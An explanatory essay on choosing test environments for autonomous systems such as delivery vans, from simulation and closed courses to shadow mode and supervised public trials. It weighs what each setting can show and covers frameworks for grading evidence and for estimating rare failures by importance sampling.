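# Choosing where an autonomous AI system may be tested before deployment: sanitized environments, limited real-world phases and what each lets testers conclude

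## The range of test environments and the basic trade-off

An AI-enabled autonomous system is a machine or program that uses artificial intelligence to perceive its situation and to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, some weapons and medical devices, and software agents that work on computer networks. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions, or take its own actions, without human supervision or control. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, found that practitioners commonly count pure software too, such as programs that manage assets in investment markets.

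An autonomous AI system can be tested before deployment in settings that range from a computer simulation, where a crash harms nobody, to public streets and live networks. The choice of setting affects both how dangerous the test is and how much the results can show about the system once it is in use.

### Why the surroundings matter so much

Regulators certify ordinary vehicles with fixed physical tests on tracks and test benches. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) describes this approach as well suited to components and vehicles of limited complexity that interact little with anything else, and gives braking tests as an example. Brakes fit this description because they perform one function and the driver decides when to use them.

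London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the difference to who recognises the context. A driver who switches on cruise control first checks that the road and traffic suit a fixed speed, and keeps checking. An autonomous vehicle has to identify the situation itself and select suitable behaviour. A standard performance test presupposes a known context, so it does not measure this new ability. A vehicle with perfect brakes can still hit a pedestrian if its software misclassifies the pedestrian as a signpost.

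Engineers also can't list every context in advance. In a 2021 study, Song and colleagues identify the unpredictable environment as one of the main obstacles to testing autonomous systems. They add that if a system keeps learning after release, the same input can produce a different result later.

Developers respond by limiting their claims to stated operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, traffic and tasks for which they design the system. In vehicle rules, the term for these conditions is the operational design domain. An official text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, uses this concept to distinguish assistance from automation. By its definition, only an automated driving system can manage every situation reasonably expected within its domain without further input from the driver.

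A company that wants to run ten driverless delivery vans between one depot and a few shops might limit them to a handful of fixed routes, in daylight, without snow, at no more than 50 kilometres an hour. London and Danks discuss a similar case, a truck that carries packages from a freight terminal to a limited number of distribution points along controlled roadways. They argue that if the same truck, with the same hardware and software, were to go to any address in a city, a regulator should evaluate it afresh, because it would have to cope with a wider and more variable set of contexts. Even fixed routes can change unexpectedly. If roadworks close one, the company has to keep the van at the depot unless the van can find its own way round.

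### From simulation to the open road

The main test environments form a rough order, according to how much contact the system has with the world outside the test.

1. Simulation: the software drives a modelled vehicle through a modelled world. Waymo, according to public descriptions that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) summarises, simulates billions of virtual miles before limited deployment on roads.
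2. Real hardware fed simulated inputs: engineers connect the actual computer, or a whole vehicle, to a simulated world. AD-VILS, one of the platforms that *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) reviews, links a real vehicle to a detailed simulation, and its developers check the results against real road tests.
3. Closed course or isolated network: the complete system acts for real in a place that outsiders cannot enter. For a car this can be the mock-up field of traffic signs and obstacles in *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment* (2018). For software it can be a cyber range, a contained network in which people stage attacks and defences.
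4. Shadow mode: the system receives live inputs and computes its decisions, which engineers record and nobody carries out. In the version that *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests* proposes, a person drives through a city while the software runs in the background, disconnected from the controls, and engineers then search the logs for decisions that would have been harmful or illegal.
5. Supervised operation in public: the system acts among real people while a safety operator, a person who watches and can take over, stands by. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes early pilots of this kind, which keep to a small mapped area and sometimes to slow loops in fair weather.
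6. Unsupervised operation within limits: nobody stands ready to take the controls, but the place, the hours or the number of vehicles stay restricted. A paid delivery service that regulators approve one city or one corridor at a time would be an example.

Simulations, hardware rigs, closed courses and isolated networks are sanitized environments because testers have removed bystanders, uncontrolled events or live connections. Supervised and restricted unsupervised operation are limited real-world phases, in which the system works among real people, traffic or networks, but under supervision or within limits on place, time or volume. Shadow mode falls in between because the inputs are real but the system's decisions reach no one. In medicine, shadow mode is called a silent trial.

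The borders between these environments are not sharp. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives a large industrial park with limited public traffic as an example of a controlled environment, though a member of the public could presumably still get hurt there. A single test can also be real in some respects and simulated in others. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found it necessary to split each test set-up into six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, the steering and braking, and the computer that runs the driving software. One of the delivery vans could drive on real tarmac with real brakes while reacting to simulated pedestrians. The usual name for such a test, "vehicle-in-the-loop", does not specify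 which of the six components were real.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a similar sequence of six stages, from fixed datasets to monitoring after release, and warns against treating each stage as better than the one before. Each stage drops a different simplifying assumption and needs its own containment. According to the paper, connecting real hardware is the first step at which a failure can reach the physical world, so testers need interlocks and emergency stops there. But a hardware test cannot replace the thousands of varied scenes that a simulator can run, nor can a supervised public trial replace a deliberate attack on the system.

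Practice supports them, at least in the car industry. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. None of the companies' plans followed a universal sequence. Testers chose environments according to the function under test and returned to earlier ones as the software changed. Software simulation was enough to test some functional behaviour but could not expose hardware failures or delays. The sample was small, and seven of the nine were recruited through the researchers' existing contacts. The study also relied on practitioners' descriptions of their work, which the researchers did not observe directly.

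### What control buys, and what it removes

In the terms of experimental science, the trade-off is between internal validity, which is how confidently testers can trace a result to its cause, and external validity, which is how far the result holds outside the test.

Suppose one of the vans brakes late in simulation for a child who steps out from behind a parked lorry. The engineers can rerun the scene changing only the height of the sun, then only the lorry's position, then only the child's coat. If the van brakes late only when the sun is low, they have a good idea of the cause. On a real street, glare, a wet surface and a cyclist might all be present when the van brakes late, and that combination might never recur. One tester in the company interviews described occasional critical failures that teams struggle to reproduce even under identical conditions.

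Removing uncontrolled events makes a test safer, easier to repeat and easier to explain, but it may also remove the event that would have caused a failure in use. A simulated street, for example, has no glare unless somebody adds it. The University of Warwick's *Test Environment* page, from a research group that works on automated vehicle safety, says that virtual environments offer scale and control, while the real world offers the exact realism of actual use. The group's driving simulator, the 3xD, can reproduce changing light, interference with communications and unexpected events in a repeatable setting, but whoever writes the scenario has to think of those events first.

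Engineers call the difference between a system's performance in a test environment and in deployment the transfer gap. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, a simulator hides failures if it is easier than real driving, while other inaccuracies produce failures that never occur on a road, so engineers spend their time on faults in the simulator.

Control does not guarantee internal validity either. Singh and colleagues note that a bug in the simulator, a hidden setting, a quirk of timing or an operator's unrecorded intervention may explain the result of a bounded test. They also distinguish repeatability from transfer. An engineer who keeps the software versions and random seeds fixed can get the same result in every run, but that result may not hold on the street.

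A closed course provides real sensor data from a real vehicle while keeping bystanders off the road. However, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that testers cannot replicate environmental conditions from one run to the next, which makes it hard to repeat a scenario exactly. A closed course is therefore less repeatable than a simulator, and it still lacks ordinary traffic. These limits are acceptable for some questions, such as whether a van stops in time for a dummy pedestrian.

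### Why a real-world test can show less than it seems to

Street tests have a strong claim to external validity because they take place in real conditions, but they cover only some of those conditions, often the easy ones, so their results do not always outrank results from other environments. A pilot that runs slow loops in fair weather reveals little about rain or fast traffic. London and Danks recommend starting with ideal conditions and making them harder step by step. This is sensible for safety, but testers learn the least from the early kilometres. For the same reason, London and Danks call a claim such as two million accident-free miles "relatively uninformative" for a regulator unless it comes with the contexts in which the vehicle drove those miles.

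A short phase can easily miss a hard case. Suppose each van covers 100 kilometres a working day, so that the fleet covers 1,000, and that the vans encounter a police officer directing traffic by hand once every 10,000 kilometres on average. In a trial of ten working days, the expected number of encounters is one. If encounters are random, the chance of having none is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%. A trial without errors would therefore be weak evidence that the vans can read hand signals, and no evidence if they never met an officer. In a simulator or on a closed course, engineers can stage the encounter a hundred times in a morning.

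More driving helps, but slowly. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, a developer would need to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. At 250 working days a year, the ten vans would take 400 years to cover the first hundred million. A change to the software can require new evidence. The test also exposes other road users to the failures it is meant to find.

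Testing on real roads can expose the system to situations that nobody thought to include in a simulator. London and Danks give finding these unanticipated contexts as one of the purposes of monitored road testing. However, a limited real-world phase is a poor way to measure how the system copes with rare situations. Once the vans have met the officer, engineers can rebuild the scene in simulation and measure how often the software gets it wrong.

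### Who decides

Developers decide where most testing takes place. In the interviews by Song and colleagues, practitioners chose environments by asking what evidence they needed and which environment could provide it. Cost and danger led them to favour simulation for tests that suited it. Shortages of time and equipment also affected how much they tested. One practitioner stressed how hard it is to know when a company has collected enough road data to call a system mature.

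Regulators get involved when tests involve the public. They may set conditions for the test. New York, for example, requires state police oversight and reporting (*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, 2025). They may also prescribe the mix of environments. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to demonstrate sound design through "simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials", and to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict criteria of credibility (UN News, 2026). According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the draft will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating states object within six months.

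Independent testers have a smaller role. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), which concerns the same UN rules, addresses inspection bodies alongside manufacturers and authorities. In the company interviews, two practitioners, one from a testing service provider, described certification as an external check that a developer may have to repeat after a failure. Another regarded the predefined certification scenarios as the minimum level of performance and human driving statistics as the higher standard.

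The company with the ten vans will probably deal with all of these parties. It can run simulations and drive its vans round a fenced yard largely on its own judgement. A trip to the first shop puts a van among people who have not agreed to take part, and a public authority will usually want a say in when the trip happens and who sits in the van.

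## Stating what the test must show

Before the company with the ten vans rents a yard or applies for a permit, it has to decide what it wants to find out. Testers can learn the van's stopping distance in a yard, but not how other drivers react to it. "The vans are safe" is too vague a claim to determine where to test, because it covers both questions and many more.

Starting from the claim also makes it harder to read too much into a result. A team that starts with the simulator gets a success rate and must then decide what it means, perhaps with a launch date approaching. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy. According to the paper, organisations usually have to work out for themselves how to get from test results to a decision.

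### The argument against fixed-context standards

In 2016 the US Department of Transportation suggested developing new metrics, thresholds and test procedures for automated vehicles and adding them to the federal safety standards. London and Danks think this cannot work. Their argument has five steps:

1. A performance standard sets a tolerance for one function in one context, such as stopping distance from a given speed on a given surface.
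2. Passing the standard shows that the function is safe in use only if something keeps it within that context. For an engine module, the rest of the vehicle does this. For cruise control, the driver does.
3. An autonomous vehicle takes over the driver's part.
4. Developers build such vehicles for situations that they cannot fully specify in advance, and there may be no person on hand to recognise them.
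5. So nobody can supply the context that the standard needs, and a pass in a fixed context does not establish that the vehicle is safe.

Driving tests for people do not establish what a test of driving software must show. An examiner watches a learner on a short course and infers that the learner will cope with unfamiliar roads. London and Danks point out that this inference assumes a simple course is enough to assess human abilities. We have long experience of how people generalise from one road to another, and much less of how driving software does.

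An experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, shows that a pass may not hold outside the conditions tested. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the Honda CR-V had earned a rating of "advanced" in the institute's night-time test of automatic braking for pedestrians. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers. When researchers put reflective strips on a dummy's limbs, much like those on road workers' clothing, the CR-V did not slow down. It also failed to slow for a dummy in black on an unlit track with the car's low beams on, though it slowed substantially with its high beams on. It hit the dummy in 84% of all the trials.

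These cars have driver assistance, so a person is still supposed to watch the road, but the recognition task is the same. Fixed tests can still be informative. In the experiment, the Subaru Forester, which had the top rating of "superior", avoided the dummy in every trial but one. Fixed tests can also track progress. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that night-time avoidance in tests by the motoring organisation AAA rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. In the same tests, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

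London and Danks go further than their fifth step and doubt that standards for recognising contexts are possible at all, which seems too strong. Dressing a dummy in four outfits under three levels of light is a repeatable test of recognition, and a regulator could adopt it. But nobody can write a complete list of the outfits, light levels and other factors that might matter. Their argument does establish that a pass covers only the contexts in the test, and that someone has to argue separately that those contexts are enough.

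### What a standard takes for granted

London and Danks list seven questions that a conventional standard treats as already answered. Four are about the world in which the vehicle operates:

- Is the set of contexts closed, or open-ended?
- Does each context have features that identify it, and how reliable are they?
- Do those features survive changes within the same place, such as heavier traffic?
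- Do they still work in a different place? (In one town a traffic cone marks roadworks. In another, residents also use cones to save parking spaces.)

The test must show whether the sensors can detect the identifying features in all conditions. It must also show how reliably the vehicle follows the relevant norms when it interprets the situation correctly, and how quickly and safely it recovers when it misinterprets it.

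Different environments suit different questions. A simulator can test behaviour well, because engineers can give the software a correct or incorrect description of the scene and watch how it responds. Testing the sensors requires real sensors, and checking whether the list of contexts is complete requires observing the actual routes.

London and Danks also argue that regulators should assess what they call an ensemble: the hardware, the software, and the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will go, how much conditions there will vary and what it should do in each situation. Suppose the company extends its daytime deliveries into winter evenings without changing any hardware or code. The vans now meet pedestrians in the dark, which the daytime evidence does not cover. On their account, real-world safety depends on how well the technology performs, whether the operator keeps the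 vehicle within its limits, and whether the assumptions match the real routes, so a flawless run in the yard is evidence only about the technology.

They want a fresh evaluation after a change to any part of the ensemble. Taken literally, this would be expensive, since software changes all the time and shops move. *R-BED* includes a possible remedy, where changing one part invalidates only the evidence that depends on it. *R-BED* describes this mechanism as untested, and it requires a good record of which evidence depends on which part.

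### Systems with narrow operating conditions

The argument is weakest for a machine that runs in controlled surroundings. For example, the operator of a driverless shuttle on a fenced track between two airport terminals decides what gets onto the track, so engineers can list nearly all the contexts and test each of them. A conventional standard would mostly be enough here. London and Danks partly agree, saying that the full range of contexts may be easier to discover in highly controlled spaces.

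The vans look similar on paper, but the company does not control the streets, and roadworks can close a route without warning. Even experienced operators have trouble with such closures. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, after restrictions and corrective actions over similar incidents in May. A freeway is in many ways simpler than a city street, with no crossings and hardly any pedestrians. So narrow operating conditions weaken London and Danks's argument only if someone can enforce them.

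### From a test result to a claim about use

Singh and colleagues give testers a way to write all this down. Their "sandbox" is any bounded, instrumented test set-up, and it can include a supervised public trial, so the term is wider than "sanitized environment". They describe it with eight elements, *S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*). For a night-time pedestrian test in the company's yard, these would be:

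- *U*, the system under test: a van with its driving software.
- *E*, the environment: the yard, a marked crossing and a dummy that stands in for a pedestrian.
- *B*, the boundary: the fence, and also less visible limits, such as which networks the van can reach.
- *C*, the variables that testers control: the dummy's clothing, the lighting and the van's speed.
- *M*, monitoring and measurement: the van's logs, and cameras that record where it stops.
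- *I*, the means of intervention: a remote emergency stop, for example.
- *A*, the artifacts, or evidence left afterwards: recordings, software versions and calibration files.
- *R*, the residual risk: whatever can still go wrong despite the controls. This includes a van breaking through the fence, but also results that fail to hold outside the yard.

This list requires testers to say which set-up produced a result, though they don't calculate anything from it. It also separates things that are easily confused. For example, a regulator's approval of the test belongs among the artifacts and does not show that the van can see in the dark.

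Suppose the van stops short of the dummy in all 200 runs, ten for each combination of five outfits and four light levels. If the runs are independent, engineers can be 95% confident that the average failure rate over those conditions is below about 1.5%. The ten runs for any single combination are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Singh and colleagues would have the company report the set-up, the assumptions, the conditions and this uncertainty together. The result supports, but does not prove, the claim that the vans will stop for pedestrians on their evening routes.

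Getting from the test result to the claim takes six kinds of assumption. *Fidelity* is about whether the test reproduces what matters in use, such as whether the dummy reflects light and radar as a person does. *Coverage* is about which situations the test includes, which is a limited range if the dummy wears only five outfits and it never rains. *Observability* is about what the testers can measure. If the logs record only braking, they can't tell whether the van recognised a person or just an obstacle. *Containment* is about which harms the set-up prevents if the van misbehaves or the equipment fails. *Transfer* is the reason for expecting the yard result to hold on the street, such as a comparison of sensor readings from both places. *Governance* is about who can audit the test, which approvals exist and how the evidence fits into the safety case, the structured argument that the system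 is safe enough for its stated use.

According to Singh and colleagues, a result misleads when testers leave an assumption unstated and the reader fills in the most favourable one. They say a wrong assumption is not in itself the problem. A company could openly state that its dummy looks like a person to radar and still be mistaken, but stating the assumption lets others check it.

### The weakest-link rule

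To decide how strong a claim the evidence supports, Singh and colleagues grade a test on up to fifteen dimensions, which include fidelity, timing, reproducibility and evidence of transfer. The grades are Strong, Moderate, Weak and Absent, plus Unclear, which counts as Absent for this purpose. Testers then pick out the dimensions that the claim cannot do without, written Rel(*D*) for a deployment claim *D*. If *e*(*d*) is the grade on dimension *d*, the strength of support for the claim is

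*E*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every *d* in Rel(*D*).

(Here *E* is a grade, not the environment *E* above.) The claim gets the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs, so improving any other dimension does not raise the claim's grade.

Singh and colleagues work through a case involving CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A developer's software completes a high share of simulated trips, and the developer claims that it is ready for safe use in a city within its operating conditions. Singh and colleagues grade controllability Strong because engineers can script the traffic and weather. Reproducibility is Moderate because simulator versions and assets change over time. Fidelity is Moderate because nobody has calibrated the simulated sensors and traffic against recordings from the road. Timing is Weak because the simulator does not run in real time, so a decision that would arrive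 too late on a real vehicle can look fine. Transfer is Weak because no field data back up the simulated results. The claim needs fidelity, timing and transfer, so its grade is Weak. The result supports the much narrower claim that the software handles the modelled scenarios in CARLA.

They add that only closing the transfer gap would raise the grade. This is not quite right under their own rule, because timing is also Weak and the developer would have to fix both. They also grade the same evidence Strong for regression testing, which checks that a new software version performs no worse on the simulated scenes. But regression testing surely needs reproducibility, which they graded Moderate. They assigned the grades themselves, without an independent panel, and these slips suggest that the rule is hard to apply consistently.

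More realism does not always help. In another of their cases, a detector catches most attacks on a physical water-treatment testbed with real controllers, sensors and pumps. The testbed is rated Strong on six dimensions but is still Weak as evidence that the detector would protect a different plant, because the test used one plant and one fixed set of attacks.

One objection is that an analyst can get a better grade by leaving an awkward dimension out of Rel(*D*). Singh and colleagues reply that safety standards, where they exist, should determine which dimensions count. They concede that the verdict is more open to dispute where no standard applies, as with software agents that use online tools. They also acknowledge that an earlier method for judging the credibility of simulations deliberately did not merge its scores into one.

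The rule may also be less conservative than they say, because a claim that rests on several moderately supported assumptions can be less certain than the weakest of them. If a claim needs three independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is only 51%. The rule is therefore most useful for rejecting claims. A company can conclude from a Weak grade that it is not ready, and see which dimension to work on, but a Moderate grade is not enough reason to go ahead.

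### Matching the vans' claims to environments

For each claim, the company starts in the environment with the least contact with outsiders and moves to a more exposed one only if a dimension the claim depends on would otherwise stay weak. London and Danks's phases of testing, which they model on drug trials, also begin in controlled settings.

Road closures show why the exact wording matters. To learn whether the van would drive into an unmapped closure, the company can delete current roadworks from the van's map and have a person drive past them while the software runs in shadow mode. The logs then show whether the software planned to go in. Learning whether the van could complete a detour through traffic, which the logs cannot show, requires supervised operation. Waymo kept that option after the California order and would continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes'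 *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

The claim about the crash rate is the hardest to support. A safety operator prevents some of the crashes the test is meant to count, so a supervised trial measures the van and the operator together. An unsupervised trial avoids this problem but takes a long time. If human-driven vans on these routes crashed once every 500,000 kilometres, the company would need about 1.5 million kilometres without a crash to be 95% confident that its own rate was lower. Ten vans that together cover 250,000 kilometres a year would take six years. The company will have to rely partly on other evidence or make a weaker claim.

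| Claim | Least exposed environment | Why a more sheltered test falls short | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Braking distance:** from 50 km/h on wet tarmac, a loaded van stops within 20 metres of the brake command | Closed course | A simulator only returns the tyre grip and brake response that engineers put into it | Whether the software gives the command in time |
| **Pedestrian detection at night:** the van stops for an adult crossing ahead, over a stated range of clothing and lighting | Closed course with dummies | Simulated light and reflections may differ from what real sensors receive | Clothing, weather and groups of people outside the stated range |
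| **Unmapped road closure:** on its routes, the van does not plan to enter a closed road that is missing from its map | Shadow mode, with a person driving past real roadworks | Staged closures include only the layouts that testers thought of | Whether the van can complete a detour or find a safe place to stop |
| **Crash rate:** without an operator, the vans crash no more often per kilometre than human-driven vans on the same routes | Unsupervised operation within limits | A safety operator prevents some of the crashes | Rare severe crashes, other routes and later software versions |
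| **Effect on other drivers:** drivers behind a van brake hard or overtake no more often than behind a human-driven van | Supervised operation in public | Simulated drivers react as programmed, and in shadow mode a person is driving the van | Whether drivers behave differently when they see nobody at the wheel |

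## Testing in simulation and on closed courses

A scenario test puts a system into one described situation and checks whether it meets a stated requirement. Engineers usually start with a sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps in front of a turning van and then hesitates", and make it more precise until a computer can run it. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels of detail, an idea that comes from the PEGASUS research project. A functional scenario is the plain sentence. An abstract scenario restates it in a formal language. A logical scenario adds a range for each quantity, such as one to three seconds of hesitation, and a concrete scenario fixes each quantity at one value. A simulator needs concrete scenarios, and one logical scenario can produce thousands of them.

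### Building, running and scoring a scenario

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that went through the whole procedure. The team tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, at a closed test site in California. They drove around part of the site with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and turned the recordings into a three-dimensional copy of the site for a simulator.

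In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses and hesitates. They varied the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian throughout. They scored each run by subtracting 2.5 metres from the smallest distance between the two centres. A negative score means the run was unsafe, and a small positive score means the car only narrowly met the requirement, which a pass/fail result would not show.

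A program then drew 1,294 combinations at random and simulated each one. About 2% were unsafe. Most of these lay close together, but danger did not depend on the three quantities in any simple way, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed the unsafe cases. For the track tests, the team chose two unsafe cases, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two from a region where every case was safe.

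Even this simple scoring rule had a flaw. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, but its sides are 0.95 metres from the centre. A pedestrian 2.5 metres from the centre is therefore 40 centimetres from the car if in front of it, but more than 1.5 metres away if beside it. So the team had to sort the unsafe runs by eye into collisions, near-collisions and harmless passes.

The same scenario takes far more work on a closed course. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform, but the equipment could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone had to start a timer when the car moved off and release the dummy when the timer ran out. About eight people spent half a day setting up and half a day doing about 25 runs.

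Test organisations standardise such courses so that results from different sites are comparable. Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars in Europe. Its *Protocol Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) specifies a standard dummy vehicle and defines the grip of the road surface by the maximum deceleration of a reference tyre at 64.4 kilometres an hour.

### What control makes possible

After fixing a fault, engineers can rerun the scene that exposed it. They can also run new software on old recordings. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, recommend replaying sensor data from real flights as a regression test.

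A deterministic simulator does not guarantee that a test will repeat exactly. Fremont and colleagues took the timings from several track runs and simulated each run five times with identical settings. Although their simulator was deterministic, the car's path still varied, because of either randomness inside the Apollo driving software or the timing of messages between Apollo and the simulator. The researchers suggest that a large spread in the paths may be a sign that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes.

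Engineers can change one feature of a scene at a time, or one part of the system. If the van stops hitting obstacles once the planning software receives their true positions, the fault was in perception.

Testers can also cause faults deliberately, such as cutting a simulated drone's satellite signal or disabling a sensor in mid-flight, at no risk to anyone. Jiang and colleagues advise connecting the real flight controller to the simulated world, which shows whether the hardware copes with the fault in time. Real flights can follow indoors, behind nets or on a tether. Software agents can be tested against staged faults and attacks on isolated networks. Jiang and colleagues say that many commercial drone developers go straight to real flights because they lack time, money or equipment, and so find their early bugs in flight.

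Finally, testers on a closed course can let a collision happen. In one of the California track runs, the car braked for the hesitating dummy, crept forward several times and then hit it. On a public street, a safety operator would have had to intervene, and testers would not have learned whether the car would stop on its own.

### Estimating rare failures

Hard scenarios show how a system fails, but not how often it will fail in use. If engineers fill a simulator with hesitating pedestrians, the failure rate rises only because of the scenes they chose. But nearly every run is uneventful if they draw scenes at their natural frequency. With importance sampling, engineers avoid both problems by running hard cases more often than they occur in reality, then giving each result proportionally less weight.

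Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scene *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Each run gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

After *n* runs, the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by *n*. On average, this estimate equals the failure rate in real traffic, as long as every scene that can occur there and cause a failure has some chance of being tested.

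Suppose one in every 1,000 of the vans' encounters with pedestrians is hard because somebody steps out from between parked cars. The vans fail in 10% of hard encounters and never in easy ones, so their true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineers simulate 1,000 encounters, half of them hard, and count 50 failures.

| Encounter | Real frequency | Test frequency | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
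|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. At natural frequencies, the engineers would have needed about 500,000 runs to see 50 failures.

If hard encounters actually make up one in 200, the weight should have been 0.01, and the true failure rate is 0.0005, five times the estimate. Testers can't detect this mistake from the simulation, and a million more runs would narrow the estimate's margin of error without correcting it. Such errors are easy to make because data on rare events are scarce. If the company's figure of one in 1,000 came from three hard encounters among 3,000 observed, the true frequency could plausibly be from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340.

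The easy cases can also distort the estimate, because each carries a weight of nearly 2. The method is right on average over many campaigns, but the company will run only one. If the van failed in one of every 100,000 easy encounters, 500 easy runs would almost certainly show no failure, and the estimate would be slightly too low. In about one of every 200 such campaigns, an easy failure would turn up and make the estimate roughly twenty times too high.

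In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues extended the technique to whole drives in traffic. The weight of a drive is the product of the weights of every decision the surrounding cars make, and it can vary enormously over hundreds of decisions. So the researchers had the simulated cars behave naturally almost all the time, and trained a neural network to choose the few moments when one should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. In one comparison, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps from the training data because those steps held no information about crashes.

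On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the crash rate per test was 3.21 × 10⁻³ in the hardened traffic and 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the estimates for each type of crash. Hardening the traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent, but it cut the number of tests needed for a given precision by a factor of only about 2,100, from 190 million to about 91,000. The reduction is smaller because the crashes have different weights, and a few with large weights can dominate the result.

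The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. It took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the chosen precision. With ordinary virtual traffic, it would have taken more than 20 million on each.

These results are unbiased only in the sense that they match what the same car would do in a traffic model built from recorded driving. If real drivers cut in more often than the model's drivers do, the estimate will be wrong for the same reason as the van company's. The model also covers only moving vehicles and the shape of the road. It leaves out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, so these add nothing to the estimated failure rate, however dangerous they are.

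### What a sanitized test leaves out

Road closures are one example of what a simulator or a fenced yard removes. The main omissions, with the failures they can hide, are:

- Unscripted people. A dummy follows its programmed path, and a simulated pedestrian follows rules. A real one may wave the van on, turn back for a dropped glove or test whether the van will stop. The software can therefore mispredict people without anyone noticing. Even the scripted dummy in California exposed one such error, when Apollo expected the hesitating pedestrian to walk round the car and moved forward.
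- Sensor noise. Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) defines "perfect perception", in which every object in an idealised field of view exists with 100% probability once the sensors would have classified it. A simulation on this basis can test the decision to brake, but not whether the camera loses sight of the pedestrian. Apollo's collision with the dummy followed just such a loss, lasting at least a second.
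- Clutter. Yards and simulated streets tend to have plain backgrounds. Software that has learned to find a lane or a person against one background may fail against another.
- Unknown events. Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019), in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing*, point out that complex systems typically fail when several things coincide, such as bad weather, an odd manoeuvre by another road user and a sensor near the limit of its range. A simulator can combine only what somebody has modelled.

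Publishing a test's scenarios also lets carmakers tune their systems to pass them. Smy, in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, reports that Euro NCAP is adding more extensive tests in real conditions for this reason. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, Euro NCAP's 2026 rules also accept virtual tests of active safety systems, which let manufacturers explore variations that would be impractical to stage physically.

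### How large the transfer gap is

In the California experiment, the team drove the seven selected cases 23 times on the track. Five of the eight runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and fourteen of the fifteen runs of cases that were safe in simulation were also safe there. This agreement is good enough to make the simulator useful for choosing track tests, but individual results could be far off. One case kept 5.85 metres between car and pedestrian in simulation, a greater distance than in one of the supposedly very safe cases, but in one of its three track runs the distance fell to 1.94 metres, a narrow miss. Another case, run five times on the track, had minimum distances ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

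The hand-operated dummy caused some of this variation, but a gap remained when the team re-simulated the track runs with their actual timings. On a measure of the worst mismatch along the path, in metres or seconds, real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully capture the effect of a slight slope. The experiment covered only one scenario and a version of Apollo from January 2019, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest.

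Later work has tried to find out which part of the simulation causes the problem. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a small model car that drove round indoor tracks with obstacles. One system used lidar and separate modules for perception, planning and control. The other was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and throttle commands.

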